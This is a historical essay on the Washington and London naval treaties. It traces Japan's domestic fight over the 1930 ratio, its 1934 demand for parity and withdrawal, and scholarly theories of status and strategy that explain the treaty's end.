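Japan's permitted share was rising as the navy's revolt grew. The Washington treaty allowed Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage in capital ships and aircraft carriers, and the London treaty allowed it almost 70 percent in auxiliary ships. Across all classes, Japan's limit was about 64 percent of the American total. But Katō Kanji compared the new limits with the ships Japan already had. He reckoned that its auxiliary fleet was 74 percent as strong as the American one, and its heavy-cruiser force more than 80 percent. The Americans had been slow to build cruisers, so although the London treaty improved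 Japan's legal position, it still allowed them to reduce Japan's relative strength by building more.

The emperor told Hamaguchi on 27 March to conclude the treaty quickly in the interest of world peace. Hamaguchi had already said he would not let the conference fail even if he lost his office or his life. The delegates received instructions to accept on 1 April. Some of the younger naval officers were so angry that they bloodied a civilian colleague's nose.

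### The delegates come home

The delegates signed the treaty on 22 April. Time reported that a crowd of 15,000 cheered Wakatsuki when he landed at Kobe in June, and that the emperor sent a 20-gallon cask of sake to his home. On 19 June another crowd welcomed the returning negotiators at Tokyo Station with shouts of "Banzai". The political scientist Jack Snyder, whom Oh cites, found that the press overwhelmingly favoured the treaty and treated the navy's objections as special pleading. The treaty's opponents had also held demonstrations, but they evidently did not yet speak for most of the country.

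Wakatsuki was less triumphant in private. He told the cabinet that the Americans had told the British everything Japan said and had often let the British present American demands, which put Japan at a disadvantage. Although he defended the treaty, his account gave some support to the fleet faction's belief that the other two powers had combined against Japan.

### Who could decide the size of the navy?

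The constitution of 1889 gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces and the power to fix their peacetime strength. In practice he acted on advice, and the constitution did not make clear whose advice counted when a treaty limited the navy. The chief of the Naval General Staff advised him directly on operations. The government argued that ministers were responsible for the navy's size, since parliament had to pay for it.

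The two kinds of advice conflicted in 1930. Hamaguchi was acting navy minister while Takarabe was in London, and his cabinet approved the compromise over Katō Kanji's objections. Katō had seemed at one point to accept it, according to the National Diet Library, but then tried to persuade the emperor to block the treaty. The navy's staff and its allies claimed that by overriding Katō, the cabinet had usurped the emperor's right of supreme command. Their claim turned a technical dispute over cruisers into an accusation of disloyalty to the throne, even though the emperor wanted the treaty.

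The accusation attracted people with little interest in tonnage. Kawada (2004), in *Hamaguchi Osachi and the London Naval Treaty of 1930*, lists the Privy Council, the House of Peers, the army and civilian right-wingers among those who joined the struggle. The main opposition party, the Seiyūkai, also took up the cause. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the Various Factions* puts its leader, Inukai Tsuyoshi, among the treaty's opponents. Supporting this argument was reckless for a party politician, because if the cabinet could not overrule the naval staff in 1930, a future Seiyūkai cabinet could not do so either.

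Hamaguchi had the support of public opinion and of Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the throne. He successfully pressed the Privy Council to approve the treaty, which received imperial sanction on 1 October 1930. But in July the Supreme Military Council had formally told the emperor that the navy opposed any continuation of the treaty after 1936. The emperor had tried to obtain an assurance that this would not bind Japan at the next conference, due in 1935. The treaty left every signatory free to take a new position at that conference.

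The navy also asked for 500 million yen for weapons to make up for the treaty's "defects", and refused to accept less than 378 million, according to *Katō's final years*, a chapter on Katō Kanji's later career. The quarrel became public before the two sides compromised. Naval limits were supposed to help Hamaguchi reduce spending, but part of the saving went to these weapons to compensate the officers who opposed the limits.

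On 14 November 1930 a young ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, where a crowd had cheered his negotiators five months before. He died of the wound the following August. Shidehara, who stood in for him, told parliament in February 1931 that the emperor's ratification proved the treaty had not endangered national defence. This could be taken to mean that the emperor was responsible for the government's decision, which was what the government's critics wanted to hear. Papers Past's *London Naval Treaty*, a newspaper dispatch from Kobe, describes frenzied scenes in the chamber.

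### Depression, Manchuria and assassination

The depression probably did more than the treaty to turn the public against the government. Hamaguchi's cabinet had returned Japan to the gold standard in January 1930, as the world economy was collapsing, and kept cutting spending. Naval limits, sound money and cooperation with the West had been parts of one programme. As incomes and prices fell in 1930 and 1931, many Japanese lost faith in the whole programme and in the party politicians who had carried it out. Officers who had opposed it from the beginning gained a much larger audience.

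In September 1931 the Japanese army in Manchuria began to seize the region without the cabinet's approval. The United States refused to recognise the conquest, and Japan announced in March 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. These events weakened the case for naval limits in two ways. Katō Tomosaburō had accepted a smaller fleet partly to improve Japan's international position, which the army had ruined. The dispute over China also made the war predicted in the 1923 defence policy seem much more likely.

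Political murder became more common. In February 1932 an ultranationalist group killed Inoue Junnosuke, the finance minister who had restored the gold standard. On 15 May young naval officers and army cadets killed Inukai, by then prime minister. Their target was party government, which his murder ended until after the Second World War. They can hardly have chosen him for supporting naval limits, since he had attacked the London treaty while in opposition.

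The plot was still connected to the treaties, since three of the naval officers involved came from the Academy classes hit hardest by the cuts after 1922. Asada thinks this was no accident, though three men are too few to show much about a generation. The public's response mattered more. Many people regarded the killers as heroes, and the courts gave them light sentences. Politicians who wanted to defend the ratio now had good reason to fear for their lives.

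The next prime minister was Saitō, who had tried to compromise at Geneva. In 1933 he had no doubt that the trouble had begun with Katō Kanji's antipathy towards the policy of Katō Tomosaburō, who had died in 1923. But Saitō could not restore the old balance within the navy.

### The Ōsumi purge

After Inukai's murder, Takahashi Sankichi, the vice-chief of the Naval General Staff and a confidant of Katō Kanji, argued that the navy had to placate its angry young officers. He used this argument to transfer authority from the Navy Ministry to the staff, contrary to Katō Tomosaburō's intention that the staff answer to the minister.

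Ōsumi, who had rejected the Geneva compromise, became navy minister again in January 1933. Under pressure from the fleet faction, he forced leading members of the treaty faction into early retirement over the next two years. They included Hori; Yamanashi Katsunoshin, who had run the ministry during the London conference; and Sakonji Seizō, the chief naval adviser in London. Sakonji's removal shows how little room for disagreement remained, since he had supported naval limits in general but opposed the terms of the London compromise.

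These men had not convinced the rest of the navy that 60 percent was enough, and most had wanted 70 percent themselves. They mattered because they would accept a cabinet's decision to settle for less. Without them, a government that wanted to compromise had few senior officers on active duty to help it.

### The publicity campaign

After the Washington conference, Katō Kanji concluded that the delegation had suffered from a lack of support at home, and a 1923 navy report recommended educating the public before the next conference. For most of the 1920s the factions argued in public through sympathetic journalists and commentators. *Return to great power competition* (2022), a study of the navy's public relations, finds that the navy lost control of this debate after the London conference and the invasion of Manchuria. From mid-1933 the navy tried to regain control by addressing the public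 directly, and the ministry's public relations office produced many booklets and pamphlets. Opponents of the treaties also worked through public lectures, navy leagues and ultranationalist societies.

The campaign makes it harder to treat public anger as an independent cause of Japan's later demands, because naval leaders could cite public opposition to an inferior ratio after they had spent years encouraging that opposition. This need not have been cynical, since the study finds that the pamphlets were remarkably complete and reflected what naval officers really thought. Pamphlets alone could not have produced the change in public opinion, as Katō Kanji's publicity in 1930 had not stopped crowds from cheering Wakatsuki. The navy's message was much the same three years later, but the depression and events in Manchuria had changed the public's outlook.

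In September 1933 Ōsumi told an American news agency that Japan was dissatisfied with the existing arrangement and would demand a change of ratios at the next conference.

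## What did Japan ask for in 1934, and what followed when it was refused?

Ōsumi had spoken of changing the ratios, but when Japanese delegates met the British and Americans in London in October 1934, they asked to replace the ratios with an equal ceiling for all three navies. Britain and the United States refused. Japan gave notice that December that it would end its participation in the treaty, left the follow-up conference in January 1936, and was free of the treaty at the end of that year. By 1941 its fleet had reached the 70 percent of American strength that its navy had wanted since 1907, but the United States was by then building far more ships than Japan could match.

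### The common upper limit

Matsudaira, the ambassador in London, and Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, spoke for Japan. *London Naval Talks*, a British wireless report, notes that they explained their proposals orally and did not put them in a single document. The clearest written version is a statement by the Japanese Foreign Office in late December, which Press Association's *Japan to Act* (1934) carried. It set out two principles:

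- A new treaty should replace the ratio with a common upper limit, meaning one ceiling for every major navy. The statement argued that warships, aircraft and other weapons had developed so far that an inferior fleet no longer protected Japan.
- The ceiling should be as low as possible. The powers should abolish offensive weapons or cut them drastically, and keep enough defensive ones.

The statement added that the inferior ratio damaged Japan's prestige and would cause "permanent and profound discontent" among its people.

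The effect of Japan's demand for parity depended on where the common ceiling was set. The chief American delegate, Norman Davis, later told a Senate committee that Japan wanted to turn 5-5-3 into either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5 (Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). A 3-3-3 ratio would have required the United States and Britain to give up 210,000 tons of capital ships each, or six battleships of the largest permitted size, while Japan gave up nothing. A 5-5-5 ratio would have let Japan build six more battleships of that size.

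Japan said it preferred a low ceiling. Saitō Hiroshi, its ambassador in Washington, offered to discard half the Japanese navy if the United States and Britain accepted the same maximum. For capital ships, halving Japan's allowance would have left it with 157,500 tons, and the United States and Britain would each have had to give up 70 percent of theirs to match it.

The list of offensive ships also favoured Japan. The Otago Daily Times' *Naval Problems* (1934) reported that Japan's delegates had instructions to seek the abolition or drastic reduction of capital ships and aircraft carriers. The Americans would need both types of ship to fight their way across the Pacific. Japan planned to wear them down with submarines and destroyers, which it classed as defensive and would have kept. Britain, which had tried to abolish submarines in 1921, would have drawn up a different list. Davis answered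 that whether a ship was offensive or defensive depended only on how a navy used it.

Matsudaira tried to make the common upper limit less alarming by distinguishing Japan's right to build up to it from any intention to do so. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934) records how the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, described Matsudaira's position to the Americans on 23 November. Matsudaira was satisfied that Japan would never build up to the limit, but he thought the other powers' acceptance of the principle of parity would make a tremendous difference in Japan.

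Matsudaira did not think his government could put this restraint in writing by accepting building programmes fixed by contract, and said it would not be satisfied with "shadow without substance". A binding promise to stay below the ceiling would have amounted to a ratio. If a treaty allowed every navy fifteen battleships and Japan promised to have only nine, Japan would still be bound to 60 percent. Without such a promise, Britain and the United States would have had only Japan's word that it would not build up to the ceiling, and a later government could change its mind.

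### Would equal fleets have given equal security?

The Americans replied that states were entitled to equal security, which was not the same as equal fleets. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, drew this distinction publicly on the day Japan gave notice (Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*). Davis made the argument most fully in January 1936, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. He argued that equal security could only mean that each country was stronger in its own waters than any attacker. That depended on distance, coastlines, bases, armies, air forces and overseas possessions as well as on ships. An equal fleet would therefore give a marked superiority to a country that geography already protected.

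Suppose the United States kept a third of its battleships in the Atlantic, while Japan kept all of its own in the western Pacific.

| Arrangement | American battleships | In the Atlantic | Left for the Pacific | Japanese battleships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington ratio | 15 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Common limit of fifteen | 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Common limit of nine | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Under either common limit, Japan would have had one and a half times as many battleships in the Pacific as the Americans, the margin Japanese planners thought an attacker needed. Britain would have been in a worse position because it had to defend its home waters, the Mediterranean and its Asian empire.

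The example depends on how many ships stay in the Atlantic. In 1934 the United States kept most of its battle fleet in the Pacific and could bring the rest through the Panama Canal. With all fifteen American battleships in one ocean, the Washington ratio gave the Americans the attacker's margin, while a common limit would have given it to neither navy. *No Ratios* (Press Association, 1934) reports a speech in Philadelphia in which Saitō made a similar objection. He argued that people who said Japan already had equality of defence always imagined the American navy fighting in the western Pacific and never the Japanese navy fighting in the eastern Pacific.

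His argument had some merit, but it supported the navy's old demand for 70 percent better than its new demand for parity. Under the planners' rule, 70 percent of American strength was enough to deny the Americans the margin they needed to attack. Japan would have needed parity for defence only if technology had made attacking across the Pacific much easier since 1922. The Foreign Office made a similar claim, which longer-ranged ships and better aircraft made plausible, but it did not explain in its statement why Japan now needed 100 percent.

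Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, noticed another weakness in the Japanese case. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1934), he wrote that the naval authorities and the press insisted Japan could not defend its shores with less than parity, while newspapers and public speakers boasted that the Japanese navy was already stronger than the American one and could easily beat it.

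### The search for a compromise

Britain and the United States rejected parity for Japan but disagreed about what to do next. The British looked for what they called a "middle course". A new treaty would begin with a face-saving preamble recognising every power's right to equality, but agreed building programmes would keep the fleets at roughly their existing proportions.

British and Japanese officers got as far as discussing numbers. The World War II Multimedia Database's *American and Japanese Delegates to the Preliminary Talks* gives a tentative schedule of new ships for 1937 to 1942.

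| Type of ship | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 6 | 2 |
| Aircraft carriers | 2 | 0 |
| Heavy cruisers | 0 | 0 |
| Light cruisers | 131,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Destroyers | 37,500 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Submarines | 17,500 tons | 60,000 tons |

The last three rows add up to 186,000 tons for Britain and 180,000 for Japan. Britain would have built many more of the ships that Japan called offensive, while the two countries would have built almost the same tonnage of lighter ones. This was an ingenious way to give each side what it valued most. But the website gives no source for the figures and reports that Matsudaira and Yamamoto refused to take responsibility for the Japanese numbers. The schedule was at most a sketch for both governments to consider.

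In his telegram of 22 November, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)*, Hull argued that starting talks on a substitute treaty would concede Japan's main demand, an end to the existing ratios. He wanted Japan to give notice alone and receive nothing in return. He thought it would then probably ask for new talks within a reasonably short time.

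The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, thought instead that the Japanese did not need concessions, only proof that Yamamoto had stood his ground to the end. Robert Craigie of the British Foreign Office wanted Britain and the United States to avoid appearing united, so that moderates in Tokyo could still argue that Japan had something to lose by driving the two countries together. When Davis remarked that Japan had already weakened the Washington treaty, MacDonald suggested that the treaty was effectively finished.

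In December the Americans declined to discuss their building programme for 1937 to 1942, and the talks closed on the 19th. Their refusal made a compromise harder but probably did not decide the outcome, because Britain and the United States could rely only on binding programmes, and Matsudaira had already said that his government would probably not accept any. By then the Ōsumi purge had also removed many of the senior officers who might have defended a compromise at home.

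Better terms in London probably would not have stopped Japan from giving notice either. The American naval attaché in Tokyo had reported on 7 September that Japan would demand equality and denounce the Washington treaty before the end of the year. In October, according to Davis in *The Chairman of the American Delegation to the Preliminary Naval Conversations*, Matsudaira assured Simon that the question would arise only if the talks failed. By 29 October Matsudaira was telling the Americans that Japan would definitely give notice, and in November Saitō said publicly that it would do so whatever happened in London.

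### Notice, walkout and expiry

Accounts of Japan's departure often merge three events that happened over two years:

- On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. All the limits still applied to it.
- On 15 January 1936 it left the second London naval conference, which the powers had called to negotiate a new agreement. Walking out did not release it from the old one.
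- On 31 December 1936 the Washington treaty expired, along with the London treaty of 1930. Only then could Japan legally exceed their limits.

The long delay came from Article XXIII of the Washington treaty, which kept the treaty in force until at least the end of 1936. To end it then, a government had to notify the United States in writing two years earlier. Otherwise, the treaty would continue until two years after a government gave notice. One country's notice ended the treaty for all five and required them to meet within a year of the notice.

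The end of 1934 was therefore the earliest useful date for giving notice, but Japan could still do so later. Simon pointed this out when Matsudaira asked whether Japan had to act alone. He said that if the powers agreed on a new treaty, it could replace the old one, and that Britain would not join in a notice it considered premature.

Japan also approached France and Italy, and both declined, according to the summary of their replies in the State Department's *List of Papers* for 1934. *Naval Questions*, a news report of 27 November, explained that Italy had much to lose and nothing to gain from ending the treaty, presumably because the treaty recognised its equality with France. The French had little affection for the treaty. United Press Association's *Full Security* (1934) printed an authoritative comment from Paris that France would never have denounced it, but since someone else had,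 "so much the better".

A joint notice would have had the same legal effect as a Japanese one, but it would have looked like five governments agreeing to replace an old treaty rather than Japan breaking away from the other four. In his note to Hull, Saitō admitted some disappointment. He wrote that Japan had hoped all the powers would give notice together, so that the preliminary talks could go forward "in the friendliest spirit possible". Since none would, Japan had been "constrained to act singly" (Saitō, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). He also denied that Japan intended to enlarge its navy.

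When Japan's Privy Council approved the notice in December, naval leaders joyfully sent the news by wireless to every squadron and base commander, according to *Denounced by Japan*, a press report from Tokyo. Hull accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Japan had followed the procedure it had agreed to in 1922.

### The second London conference

The five powers met again in London on 9 December 1935, but the American position left almost nothing to negotiate with Japan. In *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation*, Hull told Davis that the United States was "unalterably opposed" to a common upper limit and could not accept any increase in Japan's ratio. Davis could discuss small adjustments between classes of ship, but had to ask Washington before promising any.

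The Americans proposed that every navy shrink in proportion. A 20 percent cut, for example, would have reduced the American capital-ship ceiling to 420,000 tons and the Japanese one to 252,000. The gap would have narrowed from 210,000 tons to 168,000, but Japan would still have had 60 percent of the American tonnage. The plan would have saved money without addressing the Japanese complaint. The common upper limit addressed that complaint but did not satisfy the Americans about security.

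Japan's government was divided over how to leave the London naval conference. The State Department's *List of Papers* for 1936 records that the foreign minister, Hirota Kōki, told the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, on 13 January that he had overcome the navy's demand for an immediate withdrawal. Grew thought the two sides disagreed only about tactics. Japan's delegates asked to discuss other subjects before parity, but the British would not agree. On 15 January Admiral Nagano Osami explained the Japanese plan one last time, the other four delegations rejected it, and Japan withdrew.

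According to a report published as *Naval Policy*, a Japanese spokesman repeated Matsudaira's assurance that Japan had neither the wish nor the intention to match the British and American fleets. He added that Japan was uneasy about the Americans building up to the treaty limits. Japan had argued fifteen years earlier against the Americans counting unfinished ships, and the Americans were only now building the fleet that the treaty allowed them.

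### A treaty without a ranking

Britain, France and the United States signed the second London treaty on 25 March 1936. Italy, which was under League of Nations sanctions for invading Ethiopia, did not sign. The new treaty set no totals for any fleet, so it did not rank its members. Davis told the Senate committee that he regretted this, but he also thought it might help the treaty last. He believed Japan had denounced the Washington treaty because it was too rigid. Britain and the United States still wanted their equality with each other on record, so they stated it in an exchange of notes outside the treaty.

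What remained were limits on the size and guns of individual ships, which applied equally to every member. A new battleship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 14 inches. Because Japan might build something larger, the treaty contained two ways out:

- If any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. Japan did not accept it, and the United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns.
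- If a country outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, members could exceed them too, where their security required it.

Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say. In June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons, so Japan had in effect set the size of ships built under a treaty it had rejected.

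### The *Yamato* class

The suspicion was correct, but the guess of 45,000 tons was far too low. In October 1934, as the talks opened in London, the Japanese Naval General Staff had asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns. These led to the *Yamato* class, of about 64,000 tons each, nearly twice the old limit. Japan laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937 and the *Musashi* the following March. It hid them behind screens in the shipyards and described their guns as 16-inch even in official documents. The treaty did not forbid designing such ships, and construction began after it had expired.

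Japan planned to defeat a larger fleet with better ships. American battleships had to fit through the Panama Canal, whose locks were 110 feet wide, and Japanese planners doubted that a ship narrow enough could carry 18-inch guns. They expected the Americans to need years to respond. The *Yamato* class therefore fits Japan's assurance that it did not mean to match the American fleet in numbers. It fits less well with Japan's proposal to abolish battleships, although if the navy expected the other powers to reject that proposal, it had reason to keep preparing for a world with battleships.

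It also helps to explain why Matsudaira told Simon in November 1934 that Japan could hardly accept limits on individual ships without limits on totals too, because it might need to keep its freedom over types of ship. Matsudaira may not have known about the designs, but the equal limit of 35,000 tons per ship, which nobody had described as humiliating, stood in the way of the navy's plans just as the unequal totals did.

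### Did leaving improve Japan's position?

Grew had predicted in December 1934 that Japan would not start a naval race because it could not afford one. The army and navy were taking about 47 percent of a budget of 2.19 billion yen, and he expected the national debt to reach 9.88 billion yen in 1936, almost as much as the whole national income of 1930. He thought Japan would seek a compromise once the Americans showed they were serious by building up to the treaty limits. He was right about the cost, but Japan still started a large building programme in 1937 and another in 1939.

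In 1934, the U.S. Congress allowed the Navy to build up to the treaty limits. A second law, in May 1938, allowed it to grow by about 20 percent beyond them. In July 1940, a month after France fell to Germany, the Two-Ocean Navy Act authorized another 1,325,000 tons of warships, more than the entire Japanese navy's total of roughly a million tons.

The table compares Japan's overall share under the treaties with its strength in late 1941 and the Japanese navy's projections for the next three years.

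| Date | Japanese tonnage as a share of American tonnage |
|---|---|
| Treaty limits for the end of 1936 | about 64% |
| Late 1941 | about 70% |
| 1942, projected | 65% |
| 1943, projected | 50% |
| 1944, projected | 30% |

In 1941, Japan was stronger relative to the United States than the treaties had allowed, partly because of its own shipbuilding and partly because American shipyards needed time to build the ships authorized by the new laws. This improvement did not extend to battleships. When war began in December, Japan had ten in service and the United States had seventeen. Japan therefore had 59 percent as many, almost exactly the ratio it had rejected.

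The division of the American fleet between two oceans mattered more than the ratio. Eight of the seventeen American battleships were in the Atlantic, where the United States was helping Britain against Germany. Japan therefore outnumbered the Americans in the Pacific without having an equal fleet overall. It had ten battleships there to their nine, and ten aircraft carriers, several of them small, to their three.

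The longer-term comparison was much worse for Japan. It had given up a treaty that kept the American battle fleet at 525,000 tons, and it could not come close to matching what the United States then built. Katō Tomosaburō had accepted 60 percent in 1921 because he feared this outcome. Still, the treaty might not have protected Japan for long. The law of 1940 was a response to German victories in Europe, and a frightened Congress would probably have found a way out of any naval limit by then. The treaty allowed a power to ask for a conference if changed circumstances threatened its security, and to suspend its obligations if it went to war.

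Japan also lost the freeze on American bases. Matsudaira had thought his government would want to keep it, but Hull's instructions for the 1935 conference allowed its renewal only in a treaty that preserved the ratio. The loss did Japan little harm before the war. The House of Representatives refused to pay for harbour works at Guam in 1939, and the island was still almost undefended when Japan captured it in December 1941.

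The projected decline gave Japanese naval leaders a reason to fight soon. Nagano, who had led the delegation out of the London conference, was chief of the Naval General Staff by 1941. That September he urged the government to decide quickly on war, because Japan was growing weaker while the United States was growing stronger.

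## Was it rank, security or domestic politics that ended the treaty?

Much of Japan's navy opposed the Washington treaty's limits from the start, but Japan did not give notice that it would leave until nearly thirteen years after signing. An explanation has to cover both the years of compliance and the decision to leave. Three political scientists, Steven Ward, Rohan Mukherjee and Inhwan Oh, explain both through Japan's wish for standing among the great powers, but they disagree about why that wish eventually led Japan to leave. Other explanations put less weight on standing and more on Japan's ambitions in China, its plans for war with the United States, or the interests of its naval staff.

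### Blocked status

In a 2017 book, Ward tried to explain why a rising state would attack an international order under which it is becoming richer and safer. He later debated the book with Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019) in an *H-Diplo ISSF round table*. A state may accept a low rank while its people expect that rank to improve. Ward thinks the danger comes when they decide that other states will never grant their country the rank it deserves, a belief he calls status immobility. Race is an obvious source of this belief, because a country can build more factories and warships but cannot change the race of its people.

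The belief then affects policy through domestic politics. Foreign rebuffs make it harder for moderates to defend cooperation and easier for hardliners to attack it. Eventually the country's leaders change their minds, give way to the hardliners to stay in office, or lose office to them. The theory predicts a break once pessimism has spread widely, but not how many rebuffs or years that takes.

Ward distinguishes between wanting a larger share under the existing rules and also rejecting the rules, and his theory is meant to explain only the rejection. This distinction helps to explain a change in Japan's demands. Until 1930 its governments asked for a larger share, 70 percent. In 1934 they asked to abolish the ratio, although 70 percent was enough for defence by the navy's own planning rule. Anger at a permanent ranking explains this change better than defence needs do. Ward's theory doesn't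 fit the case perfectly, since Japan was still proposing a naval treaty of some kind.

Ward's main Japanese evidence concerns the League of Nations. He argues that Japan had nothing concrete to gain by leaving the League in 1933, and left because the League had rejected its justification for conquering Manchuria, which seemed to confirm that the West would never accept Japan as an equal. Oh, citing the historian Katō Yōko, counters that Japan's leaders had not fully decided to leave until the army invaded the Chinese province of Rehe in February 1933. They expected the invasion to bring economic sanctions and almost certain expulsion, which gave them a practical reason to leave first.

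### Open and fair institutions

In *Ascending Order*, Mukherjee (2022) asks why rising powers sometimes support an order that constrains them. His answer depends on whether an institution is open, meaning that a rising power can join the states that lead it, and fair, meaning that its procedures consult everyone without favouring the established powers. LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status* (2022) describes the four strategies he expects from rising powers.

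| | Fair procedures | Unfair procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Open leadership | Cooperate | Try to change the rules |
| Closed leadership | Try to widen the criteria for leadership | Challenge the institution |

In his chapter *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period* (2022), Mukherjee considers the Washington conference open and fair enough for Japan to cooperate. Japan sat with Britain and the United States as one of the "Big Three", and accepted limits on its naval building despite a growing American threat in the western Pacific. The US Immigration Act of 1924, which he calls a major betrayal, then changed how the Japanese saw the arrangement. He argues that it convinced many moderates that the West would never consider Japan its equal, and that it strengthened the treaty's opponents. On this account, we would expect Japan to have begun challenging the naval system soon after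 1924.

Mukherjee finds a similar reaction in American history. In 1856 the European powers adopted rules of naval warfare that the United States had championed, but added a ban on privateers, private ships licensed to attack enemy trade. The United States refused to sign. Mukherjee stresses its sense of betrayal, but the United States also had a military reason to keep its privateers, because its navy was small. Rank and security are as hard to separate in this case as in Japan's.

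Ward, reviewing *Ascending Order* in 2023, found the Japanese chapter persuasive but thought its explanation differed from the book's theory. The theory treats a state as a single rational actor that responds to an institution's rules, while the chapter explains Japan's turn by the gains militarists made against moderates at home. Ward also doubted that leaving an institution is a sensible way to gain status, since other states may isolate the country that leaves.

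Another difficulty is that the naval treaty did not change in 1924. Oh points out that the conferences at Geneva in 1927 and London in 1930 were about as open and fair to Japan as the one at Washington. Japanese officials may well have judged the naval system by how its leading member behaved elsewhere. If so, even a well-designed treaty could lose a rising power's support over an insult in an unrelated field.

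Oates (2023), in a review of *Ascending Order*, suggests that rising powers may want a just international order as well as a high place in it. This is hard to believe of interwar Japan, which ruled Korea as a colony and had proposed racial equality in 1919 mainly to secure its own position.

### A bargain among Japan's leaders

Oh begins with a distinction drawn by Martin Wight, a British scholar of international relations. A great power can seek prestige by holding back from using its strength, which Oh calls restraint, or by forcing others to acknowledge that strength on every occasion, which he calls assertion. Most research on status and war deals with assertion, but he thinks Japan's leaders chose restraint from 1921 to 1930.

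He argues that they did so because they ranked countries by level of civilisation. The nineteenth-century writer Fukuzawa Yukichi had grouped Japan with China and Turkey as "semi-developed countries", below Europe and the United States. A naval treaty with the Western powers moved Japan into the higher group, even with a smaller fleet. The bargain also saved money, and it lasted as long as most civilian and naval leaders supported it. The depression of 1930 and 1931 then discredited their whole programme, and the public became more receptive to officers who had always preferred a more assertive policy.

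Japanese officials cited the country's international standing when they urged restraint on naval officers. Before the Geneva conference of 1927, Japan's chief delegates warned officers who wanted a harder line that "Bluffing is inadvisable". They listed "continuing to be ranked among the nations supporting peace" as one of Japan's interests, along with its economic strength and the welfare of its people.

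The weakest part of Oh's argument is the supposed consensus. He reports that in 1927 Nomura Kichisaburō, then vice-chief of the Naval General Staff, thought a 60 percent ratio in auxiliary ships should be acceptable. By September 1928 a committee under Nomura considered 70 percent essential. Support for the bargain was therefore narrowing before the depression. The argument may also be circular if the main evidence for a consensus is that the policy continued.

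Two of Oh's dates need correcting. He writes that Japan abrogated the treaty in 1935, but the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934* (1934) acknowledges receiving Japan's notice that day. Notice in 1935 would have kept the limits in force until 1937. He also places Japan's open demand for parity at the conference of 1935–36, but its delegates had already made it in London in October 1934.

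Oh says Matsudaira Tsuneo, the ambassador in London, proposed to Hull that the United States and Japan recognise each other's predominance in the eastern and western Pacific. The proposal almost certainly came from Saitō Hiroshi, the ambassador in Washington, whose private talk with Hull on 16 May 1934 is recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State Regarding a Conversation* (1934). Oh's main argument still holds despite these errors, since the correct dates put Japan's break with the ratio even closer to the depression.

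### War plans and the naval staff

The strategic explanation is that the limits hindered Japan's aims in Asia. Its navy had planned for war with the United States since 1907, and the conquest of Manchuria made such a war more likely. The timing of Japan's withdrawal also fits this explanation. While Congress kept the American fleet well below its limits, the ratio put Japan at little disadvantage. After Roosevelt began building up to those limits in 1933, Japan was likely to lose actual relative strength under the treaty.

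Diplomats at the time also connected the fleet with China. The Foreign Policy Association, an American research group, reported in April 1934 that Washington treated Manchuria and the naval ratio as interdependent, while Japan insisted they were separate (summarized in Papers Past's *New Naval Race*). That November, Japan and Britain discussed a possible non-aggression pact. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, the British first wanted to know whether Japan would give complete assurances about China's independence and equal access to its trade.

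But leaving also freed the United States to build as much as it could afford, the same danger that had persuaded Katō Tomosaburō to accept 60 percent in 1921. The Naval Review, summarising work by the historian Peter Mauch, notes that one naval faction supported the limits because they protected Japan's position in the western Pacific and prevented an expensive race. Concern for security could therefore lead an officer to support or oppose the treaty, so that concern does not by itself explain why its opponents won.

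The bureaucratic explanation is that the treaty ended because of who controlled Japanese naval policy. The limits had deprived the navy of ships, money and careers, and the Naval General Staff wanted all three back. It gained authority over the Navy Ministry after the murder of Prime Minister Inukai in May 1932. Over the next two years the Ōsumi purge removed the staff's leading opponents, and Japan then demanded parity.

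American diplomatic papers show that the Japanese navy prevailed over the Foreign Ministry during 1934. In June, according to State Department summaries, they disagreed over ending the treaty. On 11 September a former vice foreign minister, Yoshida Shigeru, told the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, that the foreign minister, Hirota Kōki, thought Japan's position might be less rigid than the newspapers suggested. Grew's embassy took this as a hint that the budget might decide the matter. Two weeks later Hirota himself said the treaty should be allowed to expire in 1936, though he still hoped for an understanding on the size of ships.

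But the naval staff had wanted roughly the same things in 1922 and 1930, and had lost both times. Its interests explain its demands, but not why it later got its way. Naval officers also disagreed among themselves. A 1935 despatch published by the U.S. State Department recommended that America keep building ships to help a group of admirals, including Nomura and Nagano Osami, persuade a "younger element" that parity was hopeless. Within months, Nagano led the Japanese walkout from the London conference.

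### Testing the explanations against the dates

The table compares the simplest version of each explanation with six dates. "Needs a delay" means that Japan did not react when the explanation would most naturally predict it.

| Date and event | Ward | Mukherjee | Oh | Strategy | Naval staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919: racial equality clause fails, Japan joins the League anyway | Needs a delay | Outside the naval system | Fits | Explains little | Explains little |
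| 1922: Japan accepts 60 percent | Needs a delay | Fits | Fits | Fits | Staff too weak |
| 1924: Immigration Act, Japan keeps to the treaty | Needs a delay | Needs a delay | Fits | Fits | Staff too weak |
| 1930: Japan signs the London treaty | Needs a delay | Needs a delay | Fits | Fits | Staff too weak |
| 1932: Inukai's murder, staff gains authority | Fits | Explains little | Fits | Fits, after Manchuria | Fits |
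| 1934: Japan gives notice | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

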